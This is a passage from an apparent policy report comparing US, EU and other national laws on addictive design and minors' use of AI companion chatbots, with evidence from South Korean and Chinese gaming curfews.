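An intermediate version went further and would have required companies to ensure that a companion chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to the bill's history at CalMatters (2026). This general duty could have covered features nobody had thought of yet, but it would have made it harder for companies to know in advance whether they were complying.

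### New York's banned features

New York's second chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect earlier, on 1 January 2027. The text the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This plainly includes ChatGPT. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics.

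The bill names 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors. Eight of them bear on dependence. They are features that produce replies which:

- suggest the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- express personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user or are sycophantic
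- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response
- use personal matters, or facts about the user's health or wellbeing, learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults
- optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails

The remaining four cover deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, sexual material, and any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors and that the attorney general adds by regulation.

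The rule on engagement optimisation is one of the weakest. A company could still reward a chatbot for longer conversations, as Chai did, if the chatbot respected its safety guardrails and avoided the other banned features. The rules on flattery and opinions are far stricter. California requires reasonable measures against specified behaviour, while New York forbids a design feature that produces it "at any point" in an interaction, and the New York law has no defence for a company that tried its best to comply. Since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone, some may exclude minors to be safe, much as Doubao and Qwen withdrew their agents in China.

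The age check also affects adults, because a company may offer the banned features only to users it has checked and found to be adults. A user's word is not enough to prove they are an adult, though it is enough to establish that they are under 18. Companies must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may not use the information for anything else and must delete it immediately afterwards, with an exception for legal compliance.

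A separate New York law, also in force from 1 January 2027, concerns chatbots built into social platforms and online games. New York State Senate's *Section 1540 Privacy by default and parental approvals* (2026) requires platforms to switch off any built-in AI companion for minors unless a parent turns it on. The law uses the 2025 law's narrower definition of a companion. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539* also exempts game characters that stay within the fiction and do not start or sustain talk about the player's real life.

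### A 15-year-old and yesterday's argument

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York tells a general-purpose chatbot on Tuesday evening that her best friend, Jess, has stopped speaking to her after an argument. On Wednesday evening she opens the app and types only that she is back. The company knows her age. The chatbot gives a warm reply of the kind a companion might produce, and the two states' laws treat its parts differently:

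| Part of the reply | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about you." | Banned: suggests human emotion and a relationship | Company must try to prevent claims of consciousness or emotion |
| It mentions Jess by name | Banned: a personal matter from an earlier session | Memory off unless a parent turns it on |
| "How are you feeling about it today?" | Banned: unprompted question about emotions | Allowed |
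| "You handled it with such maturity." | Banned if it is flattery, however mild | Covered only if excessive and out of proportion |
| "I think she was out of line." | Banned: a personal opinion | Probably allowed |
| "You can always come to me." | Probably banned: implies a relationship | Company must try to prevent encouragement to rely on it emotionally |

In New York, a chatbot that followed the law would have to wait for her to bring up the argument again. It could then use what she told it for the rest of the session, up to the 12-hour limit. It could ask what happened, suggest ways to approach Jess, and encourage her to talk to a parent.

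The ban on using earlier sessions matters more than the 12-hour limit, though news reports and summaries tend to mention the limit. If she closed the app and came back after an hour, the chatbot still could not mention Jess. The 12-hour limit matters when someone leaves one session open overnight. The bill does not define a session, so it is unclear whether reopening Tuesday's conversation thread starts a new one. That makes no difference in this example, because a day has passed.

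New York's memory rule, unlike California's, has no exemption for information needed for a child's safety. If the girl had told the chatbot on Tuesday that she had thought about hurting herself, it could not use that information on Wednesday. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The bill as passed bans only the use of such information, so a company could still store it.

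The ban on opinions could also backfire. If the girl was in the wrong, a good friend would tell her so. But a chatbot that wrote "I think you owe Jess an apology" would be giving an opinion, just like one that took her side. It could instead mention that apologies often help to end arguments, but the rule would make both flattery and honest disagreement harder.

The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the text has no rule for counting violations. If a court treated all six parts of the reply as separate violations, the maximum would be $150,000. If it counted one violation per child, the maximum would be $25,000. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to give up its profits, or to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

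### Addictive feeds

Social media laws had shifted earlier from requiring notices to regulating design. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds", which both laws essentially define as feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. In practice, the laws regulate adaptation, so they can cover a feed that nobody has trouble closing and leave out an endless feed in date order.

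Both acts require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor such a feed, and both restrict notifications at night. SB 976 also covers notifications during school hours and sets a default limit of one hour a day on addictive feeds. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) announced the signing of SB 976 on 20 September 2024. New York's act takes effect 180 days after the attorney general's office issues the necessary rules. A February 2026 copy of the state code, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500* (2024), still included that condition. In December 2025 New York also enacted a law requiring warning labels for children on platforms with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll, according to 607NewsNow's *Hochul signs legislation requiring warning labels for children on social media platforms*.

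AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, targets features that hold users' attention even without adapting to them. Platforms must either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off altogether (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Another bill in the package puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon.

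### Who objects, and what changed as a result

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, arguing that the bill defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s and would cut them off from "essential information and experiences". Supporters reply that parents cannot compete with a platform's engineers and algorithms, which is a reason to regulate design but does not answer the complaint about breadth. A broad definition could make it cheaper for platforms to turn younger users away than to redesign for them, while a narrow one would let platforms keep those users by removing a few features.

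The Business Council of New York State made a similar complaint about S. 9051. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, criticized an earlier version that would have banned chatbots from using the words "I", "my" and "me", even in a sentence like "I found three options for you". That version would also have let private individuals sue for punitive damages. The legislature dropped both provisions but kept the broad definition of a chatbot, the 12-hour rule and the ban on opinions. The council said the ban on opinions would prohibit a tutoring chatbot from writing "I think you did a great job on that answer".

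The council also wanted an exemption for education, and did not get one. Its objection to the age check is stronger than its warnings about lawsuits, because adults who have nothing to do with the problem must prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. But a rule that applies only when a company already knows a user's age gives companies a reason not to find out. SB 243 had that weakness, and Adam's Law fixes it by requiring companies either to determine users' ages or to apply most of the child protections to everyone.

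Some neutral observers also worry that the law is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Common Sense Media's Jim Steyer called the law the country's strongest on AI and child safety. It could be both vague and the strongest of its kind. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the terms, but companies have only about two months from the signing until the law takes effect.

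California legislators negotiated over SB 1119 for longer and eventually won OpenAI's support. In July, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill as too prescriptive. TechNet, an industry group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups. The final text removes much of the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties towards minors, and it exempts smaller companies from the audits until 2032. Some child safety groups had wanted a stronger bill. They got tighter limits on notifications, but the final text dropped researchers' access to audit data that might have shown whether the limits work.

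Legislators also sometimes overstated the evidence. Studies have not shown that chatbots are addictive for children in general, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2023, a companion to SB 1119, states that many studies "point to the addictive nature of these chatbots". Neither Adam's Law nor New York's bill depends on that claim, since neither requires proof that a child is addicted.

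### Free speech

The First Amendment is the main legal threat to these laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether a feed that responds only to how users behave is also expression. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, then challenged California's SB 976. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not those on feeds.

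In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the western states declined to block California's feed restrictions. It reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each platform's algorithm works, and that NetChoice had not shown the law was invalid as a whole. Individual companies could still bring their own challenges. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, because it regulated speech based on its content. The court considered the challenge to the age checks premature because they would not begin until 2027.

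This reasoning suggests that Adam's Law is safer from a free-speech challenge than New York's. A two-hour limit applies whatever the chatbot writes, while applying New York's law requires reading a reply to see whether it contains flattery or an opinion. New York could respond that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Setzer case, or that a product imitating a child's friend is deceptive. The deception argument is stronger for a chatbot that claims to have feelings than for one that gives a view on Jess. California's law is also vulnerable, because some of its rules concern content and the ruling on notifications shows that even a limit on delivery can fail.

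Age checks also burden adults who want to read or talk about lawful subjects. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. That precedent only partly helps chatbot laws, because states may keep pornography from minors but have no comparable power over ordinary conversation.

### Other states and Congress

LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, most recently Hawaii. The Congressional Research Service lists others in Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Washington, and notes that most state chatbot laws take effect in 2027 or later. State officials have also argued that existing law covers some of this conduct. In a letter cited in the California committee's July analysis, 42 attorneys general told AI developers that sycophantic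 and delusional outputs are "dark patterns". Gluck expects that other legislatures may copy either California's approach, which relies on risk assessments, audits and parental controls, or New York's list of bans.

Members of Congress have introduced many bills, but Congress has passed no comparable law. As of August 2026, pending bills included the GUARD Act, which would require age verification, and the CHAT Act, which would add parental controls. The Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from using a minor's personal data to profile the minor or train a chatbot. Two bills share the name CHATBOT Act. One concerns parental controls, and the other would stop chatbots in fields such as health care from implying that they hold a professional licence.

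A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further, or it could override state rules, which is called preemption. Companies that operate nationally would benefit from a single standard, since a chatbot that is lawful for 15-year-olds in California may be unlawful for them in New York. But if a weak federal standard preempted state laws, children in both states would lose protections. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt child safety rules.

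An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. Levy reported at the end of October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI, so the first real test of these limits is likely to come in the states.

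## European rules and those of other countries

California and New York regulate how chatbots may treat children. The European Union's AI Act protects users of any age, but only against serious harm, and most dependence probably falls short of that. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, has since put forward two bills about design, the KIDS Act for minors and the Digital Fairness Act for all consumers. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither bill is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would first have to agree on each text.

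### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". For manipulation, the technique must also impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they would not otherwise have made. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

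Suppose a lonely woman is restless on evenings when her companion chatbot is unavailable, but otherwise sleeps, works and sees her family. She is emotionally dependent on it, but a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. The company could cite Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, in which friendlier chatbots increased attachment without measurably damaging emotional health. Her loneliness may not count as a vulnerability either, since the Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

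The Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 discuss a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, but the harm in that example is suicidal behaviour. Another example is a game that uses AI to give children unpredictable, personalised rewards so that they play compulsively. Dependence therefore matters under Article 5 mainly when it leads to more serious harm.

Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the ban was not designed for people who form relationships with chatbots. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that, outside Article 5, the Act has treated companion chatbots as a low-risk product with only basic transparency duties. The main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but Woebot's users showed that this is a weak safeguard against attachment.

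### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services and reduce them. The Commission can fine these large platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It has to show only that a platform assessed the risk of addiction badly or did too little about it, not that any particular person became addicted.

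The Commission got its quickest result with TikTok Lite, a version of the app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the scheme within days. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to get around this by launching another scheme. The Commission closed the case after 105 days without finding that the rewards were addictive.

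A case about TikTok's main app has moved more slowly. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings two years later. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, and suggested that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos could put them in "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine could be around $11 billion. Infinite scroll and the recommender are central to TikTok's product, so they would be much harder to give up than a voucher scheme in two countries.

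The finding was still preliminary in late September 2026, when *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) reviewed the Commission's cases. In April 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta, but it concerned children under 13 getting onto Instagram and Facebook, not addictive design. The Commission has also opened proceedings against Snapchat over its protection of minors, and according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), those proceedings raise the question of compulsive use.

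The DSA has little effect on a stand-alone chatbot, because private conversations with an AI do not make an app a platform for users' posts. However, a social network has to consider the risks of a chatbot inside it. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that its 2025 guidelines on Article 28 recommend safeguards on some AI features. The guidelines also recommend that, for minors, platforms turn off by default features that contribute to excessive use. Platforms may choose other ways to comply.

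Critics also doubt that the existing rules work in practice. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that enforcement is too complicated and slow to stop the harm. The two years it took to reach preliminary findings on TikTok support that complaint, though a regulator should expect to need strong evidence before penalising a company's core design.

### Italy's fine against Replika

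In February 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the parent company of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The app had no real age check, and the authority worried that a chatbot meant to influence people's moods could be risky for children and emotionally fragile users. Luka then removed erotic role-play worldwide, which caused the user distress described earlier.

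In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no effective way to keep children out. It also began a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

These are breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but causing emotional dependence is not itself a breach. A company that identified a legal basis for its processing, explained it clearly and checked ages could still make adults dependent. Data protection law has a practical advantage, because a regulator can inspect a privacy notice or an age check without first proving that a chatbot affected anyone psychologically.

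### The KIDS Act

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". Its design rules would apply to every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18, so a company could not avoid the rules by not asking users' ages.

Article 9 covers social networks and video-sharing platforms. Companies must not design or run them to make minors use them compulsively or excessively, and a design likely to have that effect breaks the rule even if nobody intended it. Galissaire lists the features it identifies:

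- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- pressure to return regularly or lose benefits, as with a daily streak

Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Their makers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Companies must assess the risks before release, and all but small companies must keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

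Roeingh argues that defining companions and general chatbots separately makes little difference, because the same duties apply to both. The shared duties would help enforcement, because makers of general-purpose chatbots would find it harder to argue that they are exempt than they do under New York's 2025 law.

The word "likely" poses a harder problem, because a company would have to predict dependence that develops over weeks or months, in an age group that most studies of attachment to chatbots exclude. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message could be harmless on its own, so checking replies one at a time could miss their combined effect. The proposal does not specify how a company should distinguish a child who is comforted from one who has become dependent.

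Roeingh also worries that Article 14 does not expressly mention training, which is often why chatbots are agreeable and human-like. But the duty covers the chatbot's behaviour whatever its cause, so this gap matters less than it may seem. A company could reward its model for users' approval, but would still have to stop it from simulating relationships in ways likely to create dependence.

Unlike New York's new law, the memory rule has an exception that would let a chatbot use a child's earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The exception would protect children only if the company stored some of their most sensitive conversations and had software that recognised when a disclosure mattered.

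Children under 13 generally could not open their own social media or video accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini-account" set up by a parent. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that these accounts would allow at most one hour of use a day. The age limits do not apply to chatbots, but the companies that run them would have to estimate or check users' ages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. The European Parliament had called for a stricter approach in a non-binding resolution, which proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, according to its *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

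Fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue. The largest platforms would have to submit compliance plans and have new products independently audited, and the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days, according to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called this "reversing the burden of proof". The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise chatbots and those that enforce the DSA would supervise platforms, so a social network with its own chatbot might deal with both.

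CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, objects that the bill duplicates other laws and that records linking children to their parents would attract criminals. The European Consumer Organisation shares the concern about privacy and says age verification is no "silver bullet", though it wants better protection for children.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to any business selling to consumers in the EU. Under Article 17, companies would have to let users switch off any feature that was designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*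 (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026).

Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), citing media reports on the draft, describes the AI interactions as AI systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting. That appears to include the main attraction of a companion app. If the final wording is similar, an adult could turn off that behaviour in ChatGPT and still have a useful assistant, but it is less clear what would remain of Replika.

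Together, the two proposals would treat minors and adults quite differently:

| Practice | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, endless feeds and streaks | Banned on social and video platforms if intended or likely to encourage compulsive use | User can switch them off |
| Chatbots that simulate relationships | Banned if likely to create emotional dependence | User can probably switch the simulation off |
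| Paid loot boxes | Banned | Odds disclosed; user can switch them off |
| Paying to win or progress in a game | Banned | Allowed |
| Deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Banned | Banned |

The ban on manipulative interfaces could protect dependent adults better than the off switch. Article 10 forbids interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", and an annex lists ten practices that are always unfair, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Repeated messages from a companion chatbot pleading with a user to stay after she says goodnight are arguably attempts to make her reverse such a decision. A company might argue that a chatbot's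 words are not part of its interface, and a court would have to decide.

The bill also changes who counts as vulnerable. Besides age, disability and credulity, it recognises any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, since loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The lonely woman in the earlier example might have a better claim than under the AI Act, but only if her loneliness were severe enough to impair her judgment.

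The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) links those fines to a separate enforcement reform proposed at the same time. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

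### Who should have to press the switch?

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies turned consent to tracking into an obstacle course, and the frustration that followed became an argument for weakening privacy law. Article 17 could end the same way if companies bury the switch in confusing menus. (A separate article forbids interface designs that undermine compliance, which should help if regulators enforce it.)

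The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and spoil the service for consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to test how to keep them online for longer than they intended. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that such features stay off until users turn them on. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, and people who answer such consultations are not typical consumers.

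The Commission's concern for consumers is reasonable where a feature is useful to most people. Adults can enjoy autoplay or a friendly chatbot without being dependent on either. An off switch also helps people who want to limit their own later use, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that many social media users do use such limits when offered them. But an off switch does least for people who cannot stop, because someone who deletes a companion app and reinstalls it an hour later can just as easily turn a feature back on. A switch that kept the feature off for a day or a week would suit such people better.

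The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes the opposite objection. ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause it, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. It is right about the diagnosis, and the Commission's own researchers invite the charge of confusing engagement with addiction. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026) describes such design as aimed at "captivating attention and maximising user engagement", a description that would also fit a novel. But consumer law can restrict a practice without a recognised diagnosis, as rules against misleading prices do. ITIF's objection to the vague definition is stronger, because if regulators do not say how they will recognise excessive use, companies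 will not know which of their features need a switch.

The impact assessment estimates benefits of €13.7 billion a year, against annual costs to business of €678 million. The benefits include the value of time that people lose to unfair practices, so the estimate depends on what counts as lost time. Becker and Murphy would object to counting an evening on an engaging app as lost if the user chose to spend it that way.

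Consumer groups broadly support the bill, though Euroconsumers warned that "strong rules only matter if they are properly enforced" (Kitson, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, 2026). Some politicians want to go further than making such features easier to switch off. On 2 November a Dutch MP proposed a national ban on "harmful addictive design features" (Euronews, *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'*, 2026).

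### Australia, Britain and Brazil

A binding industry code under Australia's Online Safety Act has applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Companies must keep children away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and may need to check users' ages to do so. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, enforces the code, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

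Fraser and colleagues call such measures "locks and blocks" and distinguish them from "relational" measures, which target unhealthy bonds with a chatbot. They judge Australia strong on blocking content and holding companies to account but weaker on relational measures. A chatbot that never mentions sex or self-harm could comply with the rules while telling a 14-year-old that it cannot live without her. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is a separate law and does not address this problem.

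Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search several websites or let users share what they create. A private conversation with a companion chatbot may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. These duties would not address dependence, because it is legal for a chatbot to flatter users or beg them to stay.

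In their risk assessments, services covered by the British Act that children are likely to use must consider features that affect how much children use them, such as autoplay. The British government also plans to ban under-16s from social media, but Parliament had yet to approve this in November 2026, according to Beijing Business Today. The same article reports that France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban for under-15s over free expression, privacy and age checks.

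Brazil's 2025 law on children's safety online, in force since March 2026, addresses compulsive use more directly. Digital products that children are likely to use must have default settings that prevent compulsive use. The law also targets features that artificially prolong use, such as autoplay and rewards for time spent. It is broad enough to cover chatbots, but unlike China's Measures, it does not specifically require companies to respond when a user becomes emotionally dependent on an AI.

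### Harms, features and duties

These laws differ most in what a regulator would have to prove:

| Law | Standing in late 2026 | What the regulator must show | Stand-alone chatbots covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Manipulation or exploitation, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | Yes |
| DSA | In force | Inadequate protection of minors, or failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Mostly not |
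| GDPR | In force | Unlawful handling of personal data | Yes |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | Design intended or likely to encourage compulsive use, or likely to create emotional dependence | Yes, for minors |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | No off switch for a feature meant, or foreseeably likely, to encourage compulsive use | Yes, for certain interactions |
| Australian code | In force | Failure to protect children from listed kinds of content | Yes |
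| Brazilian law | In force | Failure to prevent children's compulsive use by default | Probably |

The AI Act defines the harm, so it does not punish companies for harmless attachment, but it also does not cover most dependence. A list of features is easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether autoplay is on. Lists go out of date, though the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update parts of its list without a new law. Lists also suit feeds better than chatbots, because a company can remove infinite scroll more easily than needy language that a chatbot generates in wordings nobody wrote in advance.

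A general duty, like the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks, can cover a tactic that no legislator foresaw. Fraser and colleagues want an open-ended duty of care for companion chatbots, because companies that control people's intimate relationships have a power over them that narrow rules don't address. Such a duty could protect the lonely woman whom the AI Act leaves out, even if her dependence never made her ill. But companies wouldn't know exactly what the duty required. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by naming a few practices that always breach the duty, such as having a chatbot plead with a user who has said goodbye, and by requiring companies to test for other breaches by asking users over several months how they cope when the chatbot is unavailable.

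## Evidence on whether legal limits reduce use or dependence

The laws written for chatbots are too new to have shown results. China's Measures took effect in July 2026, and most of the California and New York rules start in 2027. Older limits on other products provide better evidence. South Korea and China have restricted children's gaming, and since December 2025 Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. Most evaluations of these limits measured whether children used the product less, but few measured whether fewer children were dependent on it.

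### South Korea's midnight ban

From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The government wanted to prevent internet addiction and help children get enough sleep. Meta's settlement with 48 American states uses the same hours.

Park and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, used a national survey to compare about 142,000 adolescents covered by the ban with about 102,000 who were too old for it. They subtracted the change in the older group's internet use from the change in the younger group's. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as faster connections. The ban cut internet use by 3.6 minutes a day in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 the effect was no longer statistically significant. Neither internet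 addiction nor hours of sleep changed.

A small average reduction could reflect a large effect on a few children. If 6% of under-16s had been playing for an hour after midnight and the ban stopped all of them, average use would fall by 3.6 minutes. But those children should then have slept longer, and the survey showed no gain in sleep.

*Protecting consumers from themselves* (2020) used records of individual players' gaming and spending, which are more reliable than children's memories. The ban reduced play overall, but it had less effect on heavy gamers and increased play among the heaviest. Heavy play is not the same as addiction, but people who have lost control of their gaming are likely to be among the heaviest players. They also have the strongest reason to make up lost hours during the day or to borrow an adult's account. The ban therefore seems to have reduced play most among children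 who were less likely to be addicted.

South Korea's government decided in 2021 to abolish its gaming curfew for children. According to Bahk's *Korea to lift game curfew for children*, ministries said the ban was having no positive effect and had not kept up with changes in gaming. They promised to give children and parents more control instead.

### China's limits on gaming

China set much stricter limits. From November 2019, game companies could let under-18s play for at most 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, they have been allowed to let minors play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

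In November 2022 a government-run industry body declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved", as The China Project (2022) reported. Its evidence was about playing time, not addiction. More than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, a modest rise from 68% a year earlier. The rule allows at most three hours in an ordinary week, which suggests that up to a quarter of young gamers were still exceeding the limit.

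The largest independent study reached a much less favourable conclusion. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, obtained play records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build mobile games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion Chinese profiles (one person can have many) in the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule began. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They later repeated the comparison for the 2021 rule:

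| | Before 2019 rule | After 2019 rule | Before 2021 rule | After 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with heavy play in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average play per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Both measures rose after each rule. The 2019 rule probably did not cause the increase, because heavy play rose more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Sweden and several other countries. The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks around the 2019 rule, and again found no fall.

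A serious weakness of the study is that its records did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020, and Zendle and colleagues think the share in their data was probably similar. If so, total play would have fallen by only about 6% even if every child in China had stopped playing. Average play rose by 7% after the 2019 rule, so an ordinary change in adult play could have hidden the rule's entire effect on minors. The researchers had also decided in advance that only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice. A drop in play among minors could not have halved heavy play unless minors made up about half of the heavy players.

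Zendle and colleagues still think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. They suggest that children may have borrowed adults' accounts, or moved from large companies' games to games from small developers that do not check ages. Both are plausible, but the data support only the conclusion that heavy play did not become rarer across these games as a whole.

### Less time online, but no better grades

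In the working paper *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used a national household survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the 2021 rule. The main results are for high school students. Relative to the adults, minors cut their time online by 56 minutes a day, about a fifth of the 259-minute average. The share who played games at all fell by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58%. The share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 points, from 24%, though this estimate is less certain.

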